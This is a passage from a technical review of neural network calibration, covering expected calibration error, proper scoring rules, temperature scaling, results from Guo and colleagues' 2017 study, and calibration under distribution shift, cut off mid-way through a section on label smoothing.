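# Large-scale audits of neural network calibration across architectures and training regimes

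## What calibration is and how an audit measures it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or news articles, into a fixed set of classes. Most neural network classifiers assign a probability to each class, and the probability of the class they choose is called their confidence. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and the share of answers that are correct. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated classifier gives at 80% confidence are correct. Anyone who uses confidence to decide what to do next relies on calibration. For example, a hospital might send low-confidence scans to a doctor and accept the classifier's answers for the rest, which is safe only if high-confidence answers are rarely wrong.

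Weather forecasters were comparing their forecasts with outcomes a century ago. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, or 53% of the time. Research on neural network calibration took its present form with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which reported that the deep networks of the day were overconfident, meaning that their average confidence exceeded their accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) then found several newer families of image models well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found a later generation underconfident, with average confidence below accuracy. The three neural network studies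 tested different networks and computed calibration error in different ways, so comparing their results has to start with how each one measured the error.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a neural classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

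The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier chooses the first class with confidence 0.665.

Softmax gives a network's outputs the form of probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that answers given two-thirds confidence are right two times in three. Checking this requires many predictions on labelled test data, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

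### The top answer and the whole vector

Write Ŷ for the class that the model chooses, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Among all inputs that receive confidence p, in other words, the chosen answer is correct with probability p. This is top-label calibration, and it ignores the probabilities of the classes that the model did not choose. Calibration of the whole vector is stricter. If f(X) is the full list of probabilities for an input X, it requires

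P(Y = k | f(X) = q) = qₖ, for every class k and every vector q.

Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for a large group of inputs, and the classes actually occur in shares of 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated, but the other two probabilities are badly wrong. A user who wanted to know the most likely alternative would choose the second class instead of the third.

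Most audits test only the weaker condition because the stronger one is hard to check. Checking it requires many test inputs with nearly the same full probability vector. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) put the practical limit at around four or five classes. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in many audits of image models, has 1,000 classes.

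A model can meet the weaker condition even when its confidence is wrong for every patient. Gupta and Ramdas imagine two equally common kinds of patient, each of whom receives a diagnosis with confidence 0.6. The diagnosis is right 20% of the time for one kind and always right for the other. Average accuracy is therefore 60%, which meets the condition, but the stated probability is off by 0.4 for every patient. For this reason, Gupta and Ramdas propose reserving the name "top-label calibration" for a condition that must hold separately within each predicted class. Minderer and colleagues use the name for the weaker condition, as we do here.

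### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two test inputs share exactly the same value, and accuracy at a confidence of exactly 0.8 can't be measured directly. Researchers usually group predictions of similar confidence into bins instead. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, while overconfident bins fall below it and underconfident bins above it. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that placing a marker at the centre of the bin, instead of at its average confidence, can put a perfectly calibrated model off the diagonal by up to half the bin's width. The diagram also doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so papers often print a histogram of confidence next to it.

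Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n predictions in bins B₁, B₂ and so on,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in a bin, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are correct and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. Consider 1,000 predictions that fall into three groups:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
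|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.065. Mean confidence is 0.850 and overall accuracy is 0.795, so the model is overconfident by 0.055 on average. The ECE is larger because it takes the absolute value of each group's gap before adding. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (Vasilev and D'yakonov, 2023) gives an equivalent form of the formula that can be worked out with counts of correct answers. The confidences imply 570, 225 and 55 correct answers in the three groups, and the actual counts are 540, 195 and 60. ECE adds the differences of 30, 30 and 5 to get 65 in 1,000. In the overall averages, the 5 extra correct answers in the last group offset 5 of the 60 missing from the first two, which leaves 55 in 1,000, or 0.055.

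ECE is therefore at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and it equals that gap when every bin errs in the same direction. Because ECE has no sign, a value of 0.065 could come from an overconfident or an underconfident model, so a careful audit also gives the direction of the error.

Auditors choose how to bin predictions, and their choices differ. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins of equal mass (the same number of predictions in each), and Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins of equal mass. Confidence tends to cluster near 1. When Gupta and Ramdas sorted the predictions of one accurate image classifier into ten equal-width bins, nearly 92% landed in the top bin. Equal-mass bins would divide that region finely. Under any binning scheme, ECE computed from a finite test set is a biased estimate, and the bias depends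 partly on the bins.

### Scores that need no bins

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score grade every prediction separately and then average over the n test inputs:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

In the first formula, pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the model assigned to the true class of input i. In the second, yᵢₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. Lower is better for both. The earlier prediction of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) has an NLL of 0.41 and a Brier score of 0.18 if the first class is the true one, and 2.41 and 1.33 if the third class is. NLL has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the model assigns probability zero to even one true class.

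Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with inputs whose true class probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0). A forecast of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gets the same NLL as the true distribution when the first class occurs, but a worse NLL when the second class occurs, which happens one time in five. Over many inputs, its average NLL is 0.64, against 0.50 for the true distribution.

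Neural classifiers usually learn by minimising NLL, also called cross-entropy. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, this recovers those probabilities, which are calibrated. But a network can be calibrated even if it is far from the best possible predictor. If a model gives 0.8 to outcomes that occur 70% of the time, replacing 0.8 with 0.7 lowers the expected loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves for two classes that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such relabelling would lower the loss.

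However, the model must be able to make the correction. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes on a line, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that fits a smooth S-shaped curve, cannot match these steps and is miscalibrated even at its lowest attainable loss.

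Large networks are flexible, but training them on a finite set of images can make them overconfident. A network trained repeatedly on the same images can learn the label of each one. Guo and colleagues explain that once the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by pushing its confidence towards 1. This is harmless on the training images, where accuracy is also close to 1. On new images, accuracy may be only 0.9 while confidence stays near 1, which gives an ECE of about 0.1.

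Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) observed this in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* when they trained a small vision transformer (an image network built on the design that language models use) repeatedly on 10,000 synthetic images. Early on, ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, though the network still made many mistakes. Later, the training ECE fell towards zero while the test ECE rose until it was close to the test error. Networks that saw fresh images on every pass kept a low test ECE. The same reasoning suggests why models trained on enormous datasets might be better calibrated. For these models, according to Błasiok and colleagues, lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the test loss. The reasoning gives less reason to expect good calibration after fine-tuning, where a model makes several passes over a limited dataset.

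Audits don't simply rank models by NLL or Brier score, which need no bins, because these scores mix calibration with how well a model separates correct answers from incorrect ones. For the 1,000 predictions in the example, we can score only the chosen answers by squaring the difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.151. Miscalibration contributes only 0.005 of this, the weighted average of the squared gaps. The other 0.146, called the refinement error, would remain even if every group had exactly the right confidence, because each group contains both correct and incorrect answers that the model has failed to separate. A model with worse calibration could therefore get a better Brier score by separating correct and incorrect answers more sharply.

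*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) notes that a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency of each class is calibrated but useless. An audit that reports ECE therefore needs to report accuracy as well. Some audits also use AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

Calibration error and refinement error reach their minimums at different points in training. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, tracked both while training an image network. They found that when total loss was lowest, some calibration error remained and refinement error was above its minimum. They recommend stopping training when refinement error is lowest and then correcting calibration.

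### Temperature scaling

The commonest repair divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

For the logits 2, 1 and 0 from before, the results are:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.867 |
| T = 1 (no change) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 |
| T = 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.506 |

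A temperature above 1 softens the distribution, with the probabilities approaching equality as T grows, while a temperature below 1 sharpens it towards certainty. The largest logit stays the largest, so the chosen class and the accuracy do not change. To find T, one freezes the network and minimises NLL on labelled data that it did not train on. Guo and colleagues report that this search over a single number takes a fraction of a second. An overconfident model generally needs T above 1, and the underconfident models that Hekler and colleagues studied need T below 1.

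A single temperature T cannot correct overconfidence in some groups and underconfidence in others. In the example of 1,000 predictions, the groups at 0.95 and 0.75 are overconfident, while the group at 0.55 is underconfident. Any T above 1 lowers all the confidences, which improves calibration for the 900 predictions in the first two groups and worsens it for the 100 in the third.

This limitation is useful to an auditor. Temperature scaling removes most of the average over- or underconfidence, which may come from incidental factors such as training length, and the remaining ECE reflects less uniform errors. Minderer and colleagues therefore report results before and after scaling. They fitted T on a random 20% of the ImageNet validation images and computed every published figure on the other 80%.

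### What makes a study an audit

Calibration figures from separate papers are seldom directly comparable. One team may use 15 equal-width bins and another 100 equal-mass bins, and they may test on different images or differ in whether they apply temperature scaling. An audit measures many models with the same test data, definition of confidence, bins and held-out data for any correction. Differences in the results then come from the models, apart from chance and any bias in the shared metric. It is still difficult to tell which feature of the models is responsible.

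A controlled sweep changes one factor at a time. Guo and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet, a standard convolutional image network, that had 64 filters in every layer and differed only in depth. In another series, they held depth at 14 layers and varied the number of filters. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) was far larger, covering 117,702 trained networks from a systematic catalogue of designs. Within each part of the catalogue, all networks trained for the same number of passes over the data, so a difference in calibration between two of them is likely due to their design. Sweeps on this scale use small networks and small images, so their results may not carry over to deployed models.

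Surveys of public models can cover many models, including ones in real use, because researchers don't have to train them, but they make it hard to tell what causes a difference in calibration. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), for example, evaluated 523 ImageNet classifiers that anyone can download. The recent models in the study by Hekler and colleagues differ from older ones in architecture, in pretraining (the earlier training on a larger dataset) and in the techniques used against overfitting. Any of these differences, or a combination, could explain a gap in ECE between the generations.

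Because of this ambiguity, studies disagree about which architectures are better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found that networks without convolutions, such as vision transformers, were among the best calibrated, and suspected that architecture was a major cause. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports the opposite for a newer pair of models, with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, better calibrated than a vision transformer when both learned from labelled images. Models trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, were overconfident under either architecture. The paper concludes that training data and objectives may matter more than architecture.

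Auditors can recover some experimental control within a survey. Galil and colleagues compared training methods only between pairs of models that had the same architecture and were otherwise trained the same way. Minderer and colleagues surveyed 180 models and also ran their own experiments. They pretrained one model family on different numbers of images while holding the number of training steps fixed, then varied the steps while holding the number of images fixed. These comparisons are much better evidence of cause than a scatter plot of unrelated public models, but they cover only the factors that researchers thought to vary and had the resources to test.

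## From well-calibrated small networks to overconfident deep ones, 2005 to 2017

Papers on calibration usually trace the good reputation of early neural networks to a single comparison. In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) tested ten learning methods on eight binary classification tasks, including letter recognition, two medical problems and one from the Stanford Linear Accelerator. Every model learned from 4,000 examples, and the test sets held between 4,366 and 35,222. They trained neural networks of many sizes and varied the settings of the other methods. An earlier version of the study, presented under the same title (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2005), covered about 2,000 models per task.

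In "Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning" (2005), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana judged calibration on two-class problems from reliability diagrams with ten bins, which plotted the predicted probability of the positive class against the share of cases that belonged to it. Neural networks, logistic regression and bagged trees (averages of decision trees trained on different samples) stayed close to the diagonal, where the two values are equal. Support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes, and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, seldom gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Naive Bayes, which treats the features of an input as independent, pushed its probabilities too far towards 0 and 1.

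The study also tried to improve each model's calibration with Platt scaling, which passes the model's raw output f through an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)), and chooses A and B on held-out examples. This greatly improved boosted trees and support vector machines. Neural networks gained little even with thousands of held-out examples, and got worse with few.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana attribute the result to the network's last step. A network with a single sigmoid output unit works like a linear classifier on the features that its hidden units compute, followed by the same S-shaped curve that Platt scaling adds, so it has a calibrator built in. This can't be the whole explanation, because the overconfident networks of 2017 ended in a softmax, which for two classes is the same curve. The data used to fit the curve also matters. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana warn against fitting Platt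 scaling on the training set, because if a model separates its training examples perfectly, the curve turns into a step from 0 to 1. A network's output unit learns only from training examples, so it can have the same problem once the network can separate them.

Another reason for caution is that the diagrams show only the best-calibrated model trained for each method and task. They establish that a neural network could be well calibrated on these tasks, not that most were. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on two-class tabular data and found a plain multilayer perceptron, the classic small neural network, among the three worst on NLL. The perceptron tended to do worse than a baseline that always outputs the overall class frequencies. Refinement error can't exceed that baseline's loss, so a model that does worse must be miscalibrated.

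### LeNet and the 110-layer ResNet

Guo and colleagues opened their 2017 paper by comparing an old network with a recent one. The old one was LeNet, a five-layer convolutional network from the 1990s. The recent one was a 110-layer ResNet, which has shortcut connections that carry signals past some of its layers. Both learned to classify images from CIFAR-100, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in 100 classes, with 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

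LeNet misclassified 44.92% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.85%. The ResNet misclassified 27.83%, but its ECE was 16.53%. If the ResNet was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 89%, compared with an accuracy of 72%. It still had a better NLL than LeNet, 1.50 compared with 1.66, because its better class separation improved NLL more than its overconfidence worsened it.

The two networks differ in much more than size. To find out which changes in design went with worse calibration, Guo and colleagues varied four factors one at a time:

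| Factor varied | Network | Kept the same | Classification error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | ResNet on CIFAR-100 | 64 filters per layer | Tended to fall with depth | Rose substantially |
| Width (filters per layer) | ResNet on CIFAR-100 | 14 layers | Tended to fall with width | Rose substantially |
| Batch normalization | Convolutional network | 6 layers | Slightly lower with it | Higher with it |
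| Weight decay | ResNet | 110 layers, data augmentation, batch normalization | Lowest at an intermediate amount | Kept falling beyond that amount |

Even the smallest networks in the size sweeps were somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalization makes very deep networks easier to train by rescaling the values inside them during training. It affected ECE at both low and high learning rates, but Guo and colleagues could not explain how.

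Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero at every training step. By 2015 the leading ImageNet models used about a tenth as much of it as their predecessors. Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone selects a weaker setting than the one that gives the best calibration. ECE rose slightly at the strongest setting in the sweep, though, perhaps because so much weight decay interfered with training.

### Nineteen networks before and after temperature scaling

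Guo and colleagues then measured ECE for 19 combinations of network and dataset, across six image datasets and four text datasets. A selection shows the range:

| Dataset | Network | Test error | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers, stochastic depth | 24.91% | 12.67% | 0.96% |
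| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 28.00% | 15.00% | 2.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 26.45% | 10.37% | 1.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet, 152 layers, stochastic depth | 1.98% | 0.44% | 0.17% |
| 20 News (articles) | Deep averaging network | 20.06% | 8.02% | 4.11% |
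| Reuters (articles) | Deep averaging network | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% |
| Film reviews, two classes | TreeLSTM | 11.81% | 6.63% | 1.84% |

Stochastic depth skips randomly chosen layers during training. A deep averaging network averages the word representations in a text, while a TreeLSTM follows the structure of each sentence. Miscalibration also appeared in these text models, so it wasn't limited to convolutional networks.

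Across all 19 combinations, ECE ran from 0.44% to 16.53% before temperature scaling and from 0.17% to 4.11% after it. Scaling lowered ECE in every case except Reuters, where it was already below 1%. ECE was low on Reuters and the house numbers partly because the networks made few mistakes there. It was still 22 to 29% of the test error in those two cases, compared with 11% for LeNet on CIFAR-100.

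Temperature scaling also reversed the initial contrast between LeNet and the deeper networks. After scaling, the 110-layer ResNet had a lower ECE than LeNet on CIFAR-100, and LeNet had the highest ECE of the five networks tested on CIFAR-10. Most of the deep networks' additional miscalibration was general overconfidence that a single temperature parameter could correct.

More flexible corrections support this reading. When Guo and colleagues fitted vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier, the multipliers came out nearly equal. Matrix scaling, which lets every logit influence every other, has 10,100 parameters to fit on 5,000 validation images for CIFAR-100. It left the 110-layer ResNet with an ECE of 25.49%, worse than no correction. Guo and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that temperature scaling beat every other method on images. On photographs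 of cars, sorting predictions into bins and replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin gave an ECE of 1.74%, against 2.35% for temperature scaling.

### How test loss rises while test error falls

Guo and colleagues trace overconfidence to training that continues after the network has fitted its training examples. To see what this does to test NLL, take a network with two classes, and let m be the lead of the chosen class's logit over the other. The confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). A correct answer costs log(1 + exp(−m)) in NLL, and a wrong one costs m more than that. Now suppose, for simplicity, that m is the same for every input and that the network classifies all its training examples correctly but only 90% of the test examples:

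| Lead m | Confidence | Training NLL | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, doubling the last layer's weights doubles the top logit's lead over the next and lowers the training loss without changing any answers. On test data, where 90% of the answers are correct, the loss falls slightly on those but rises much more on the wrong 10%, so NLL rises while accuracy doesn't change. If the network still misclassified a tenth of its training examples, the training loss would rise in the same way, and the lead would tend to stop growing near 2.

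In real training, accuracy can even improve during this phase. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100. Test error and test NLL both dropped sharply at epoch 250, when the learning rate fell by a factor of ten. Test NLL then rose, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting its probabilities but not its choice of class. The temperature needed to correct those probabilities rose throughout training.

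*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) helps explain why a classifier's choices can keep improving after it already classifies the training examples correctly. The paper analyses linear classifiers whose training data a linear boundary can separate. It proves that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce the loss, makes the weights grow without limit, because no finite weights bring the loss to zero. Meanwhile, the direction of the weight vector, which alone determines the chosen class, turns very slowly towards the boundary with the widest margin. Confidence and the quality of the boundary can therefore increase together. The proof covers deep networks only in restricted cases, but Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network, whose validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 as its validation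 error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, tracked test NLL separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images while training a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. After epoch 150, NLL kept falling on the correctly classified images. The whole rise in test NLL came from the misclassified images, on which the network became increasingly confident in its wrong predictions. They suggest that weight decay helps calibration because it limits the growth of the weights. Stopping early also helps, but the epoch with the best validation ECE had a significantly higher test error, a trade-off that temperature scaling avoids.

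### The calibration generalization gap

The mechanism depends on a difference between training and test data, and Carrell and colleagues turned this into a general account in 2022. They start from an inequality that always holds:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

The last term is the calibration generalization gap. They then make two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy. The first is that training ECE is close to zero, even for a network that still makes many mistakes on its training set. The second is that the gap in calibration is no larger than the gap in error:

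|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|

If both claims hold, test ECE is at most roughly the difference between test and training error. Carrell and colleagues say that both claims hold in "most supervised learning settings", without defining "most", and that neither is universally true.

Besides the small vision transformer that learned from 10,000 synthetic images, they tested other designs, including ResNets, older convolutional networks and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolutions nor attention. All learned to tell cars from trucks in images modelled on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), and the second claim held for every design throughout training. In another experiment, eight networks learned from fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, and their test ECE rose roughly linearly with their final test error. A network that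 received fresh images stayed calibrated even while its test error was high, so high error alone did not cause the miscalibration. Versions with all ten classes and 25,000 images gave similar results.

Part of the second claim is simple arithmetic. When a network has memorised its training set, its training error and training ECE are both near zero. If it is also overconfident in every test bin, its test ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 1, so test ECE is at most 1 minus accuracy, which is the test error. The inequality could hardly fail for such a network. It is more informative about networks with a small gap between training and test error, where this arithmetic doesn't rule out a large ECE.

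The account predicts that larger models will be poorly calibrated when their extra capacity lets them fit a fixed training set much better than new data. With unlimited training time, their test ECE should rise until it equals their test error. More training data should improve calibration at any model size, as should stronger augmentation or regularization, provided they narrow the gap between training and test error.

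This account doesn't fully predict the results of the 2017 size sweeps, however. When two networks both fit the training set perfectly, the gap between training and test error equals the test error, so the more accurate network has the smaller gap. Its ECE could still be higher than the other network's, as long as it stays below its own gap, but the inequality gives no reason to expect this. Any rise in ECE among networks that already fit the training data needs a further explanation, such as larger networks reaching high confidence sooner.

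Theoretical work has since proved related results under stricter conditions. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) studies models trained with a penalty on the squared size of their weights, which weight decay usually implements. It bounds calibration error on the training data based on the strength of the penalty and how close the optimiser gets to the minimum. A second bound limits how much calibration error can differ between the training data and the wider population, based on the complexity of the functions the model can represent. Both bounds apply to smooth calibration error, which is measured without bins.

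Memorisation isn't necessary for overconfidence either. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, analysed logistic regression in a favourable case, where the data follow a logistic model and there are many more examples n than parameters d. Without regularisation, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level above one half, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, but it is consistent with the good calibration results for logistic regression in 2005, when tasks with 4,000 training examples and at most 200 attributes kept d/n around 5% or lower.

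### Are bigger, more accurate networks worse calibrated?

Many readers took this lesson from the 2017 paper, partly because of its wording. Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality" for the link between capacity, regularization and miscalibration, but they say in their conclusion that advances in architecture and training have "strong effects" on calibration. Their controlled sweep is reasonable evidence that adding layers raised the ECE of this ResNet, trained with this recipe on these 45,000 small images. The evidence about neural networks in general is much weaker, because both size sweeps used one architecture and one dataset, and the sweeps of batch normalization and weight decay used one network each.

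The link with accuracy is weaker still. Among the four deep networks on CIFAR-100, the two with the lowest test errors, the ResNet with stochastic depth and the DenseNet, also had the lowest ECEs before scaling. Adding stochastic depth to the 110-layer ResNet lowered both its test error and its ECE. The 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet was deeper and more accurate than all four CIFAR-100 networks, yet its ECE of 5.48% was about a third of the 110-layer ResNet's. It was trained on 1.3 million images, and Carrell and colleagues' account would predict a lower ECE with more training data, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

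The claim that networks were well calibrated in 2005 but no longer were by 2017 rests on different measurements. The 2005 study used reliability diagrams of the best-calibrated models on two-class tasks, while the 2017 study computed top-label ECE, mostly for networks trained with published recipes on tasks with ten or more classes. The closest comparison is the 2017 study's TreeLSTM, which had an ECE of 6.63% on two-class film reviews. This suggests that the number of classes doesn't explain the whole difference, but the TreeLSTM also differed from the 2005 networks in its architecture and the kind of data it used.

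Researchers later used CIFAR images to test how size affects calibration across many more designs. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that calibration declined less with model size in recent architectures.

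## Training methods compared under distribution shift, from 2019

The 2017 study tested every network on in-distribution data, meaning data drawn from the same source as its training data. A classifier in use also receives data that differ from its training data, such as scans from a new machine or photographs taken in fog. This difference is called distribution shift, and it usually lowers accuracy. Average confidence must fall by the same amount to keep matching accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether it does, for an ordinary network and for several methods meant to improve calibration.

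The methods Ovadia and colleagues compared included temperature scaling and an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at test time and averages the predictions from many runs. Another method, stochastic variational inference, learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and averages predictions over weights drawn from it. They also tried versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they apply only to the network's last layer.

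For images, they trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five intensities each. The corrupted images keep their labels, so accuracy and ECE are still measurable. They also trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements, using 37 million examples from the company Criteo. Here they simulated shift by replacing categorical features with random values, at a probability that they raised step by step. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted test sets, then the upper quartile, which the worst quarter of them exceeded:

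| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% / 28.8% | 10.2% / 16.4% | 9.7% / 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% / 18.0% | 7.2% / 12.9% | 11.3% / 14.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% / 11.0% | 3.2% / 5.3% | 10.0% / 14.1% |
| Dropout | 3.4% / 17.4% | 4.3% / 10.9% | 8.5% / 11.6% |
| Dropout, last layer | 13.6% / 29.2% | 7.1% / 12.3% | 10.0% / 13.6% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% / 18.7% | – | 25.4% / 25.4% |
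| Variational inference, last layer | 13.5% / 27.5% | 10.6% / 14.8% | 12.7% / 16.2% |

Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and mildly corrupted images, but ECE rose steeply as the corruption grew. On the advertising data, temperature scaling did worse than no correction on both Brier score and ECE. Good calibration on in-distribution data therefore did not guarantee good calibration under shift. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method when the digits were clean, but had by far the best Brier score when they were strongly rotated or displaced. However, variational inference was difficult to get working on ImageNet.

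Ensembles did best on images. On ImageNet, their upper-quartile ECE was less than half that of any other method. On the advertising data, they had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, and the calibration component of that score was better than other methods' over most of the range, but their ECE was middling.

For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a network on messages from ten internet newsgroups and tested it on messages from ten others. None of the network's classes is correct for these messages, so ECE has no meaning. They measured entropy instead:

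H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. A useful classifier should have higher entropy on unfamiliar topics. Only ensembles consistently did, and temperature scaling did not raise it much.

### Why one temperature is not enough

A temperature fitted on clean data corrects the overconfidence present in those data. Corruption changes how overconfident the network is, but the temperature stays the same. Take a two-class network and suppose, for simplicity, that the chosen class's logit leads the other by the same amount on every image. Corruption shrinks this lead from 4 to 3, while accuracy falls from 90% to 60%:

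| Test images | Accuracy | Lead | Confidence, unscaled | Confidence at T = 1.82 | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.900 | 1.82 |
| Corrupted | 0.60 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.839 | 7.40 |

Temperature scaling makes the network perfectly calibrated on clean images. On corrupted images it reduces overconfidence from 35 percentage points to 24, which is still a large error. This matches the pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The harm on the advertising data needs a different explanation, possibly that the network was slightly underconfident on clean data. The fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would raise confidence where it was already too high.

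The members of an ensemble can disagree, which gives it information that a single temperature lacks. Suppose five two-class networks each give 0.95 to their chosen class. If all five choose the same class, the ensemble's confidence is 0.95. If they split three to two, its confidence in the majority class is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. Networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on easy, familiar images and make different mistakes on unfamiliar ones, so the ensemble's confidence falls as the shift grows.

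Ensembles contain more weights than single networks, which might have explained their advantage. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in their ordinary and dropout networks. Under medium and heavy shift, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Enlarging the ensemble up to 50 members kept helping, but five members gave most of the benefit. A five-member ensemble still requires five times as much computation as one network.

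### Four ways to train for lower confidence

Other researchers changed the training itself. Label smoothing replaces the ordinary label, which puts a probability of 1 on the true class, with a softer one. With K classes, and yₖ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, the new target for class k is

(1 − α) yₖ + α / K

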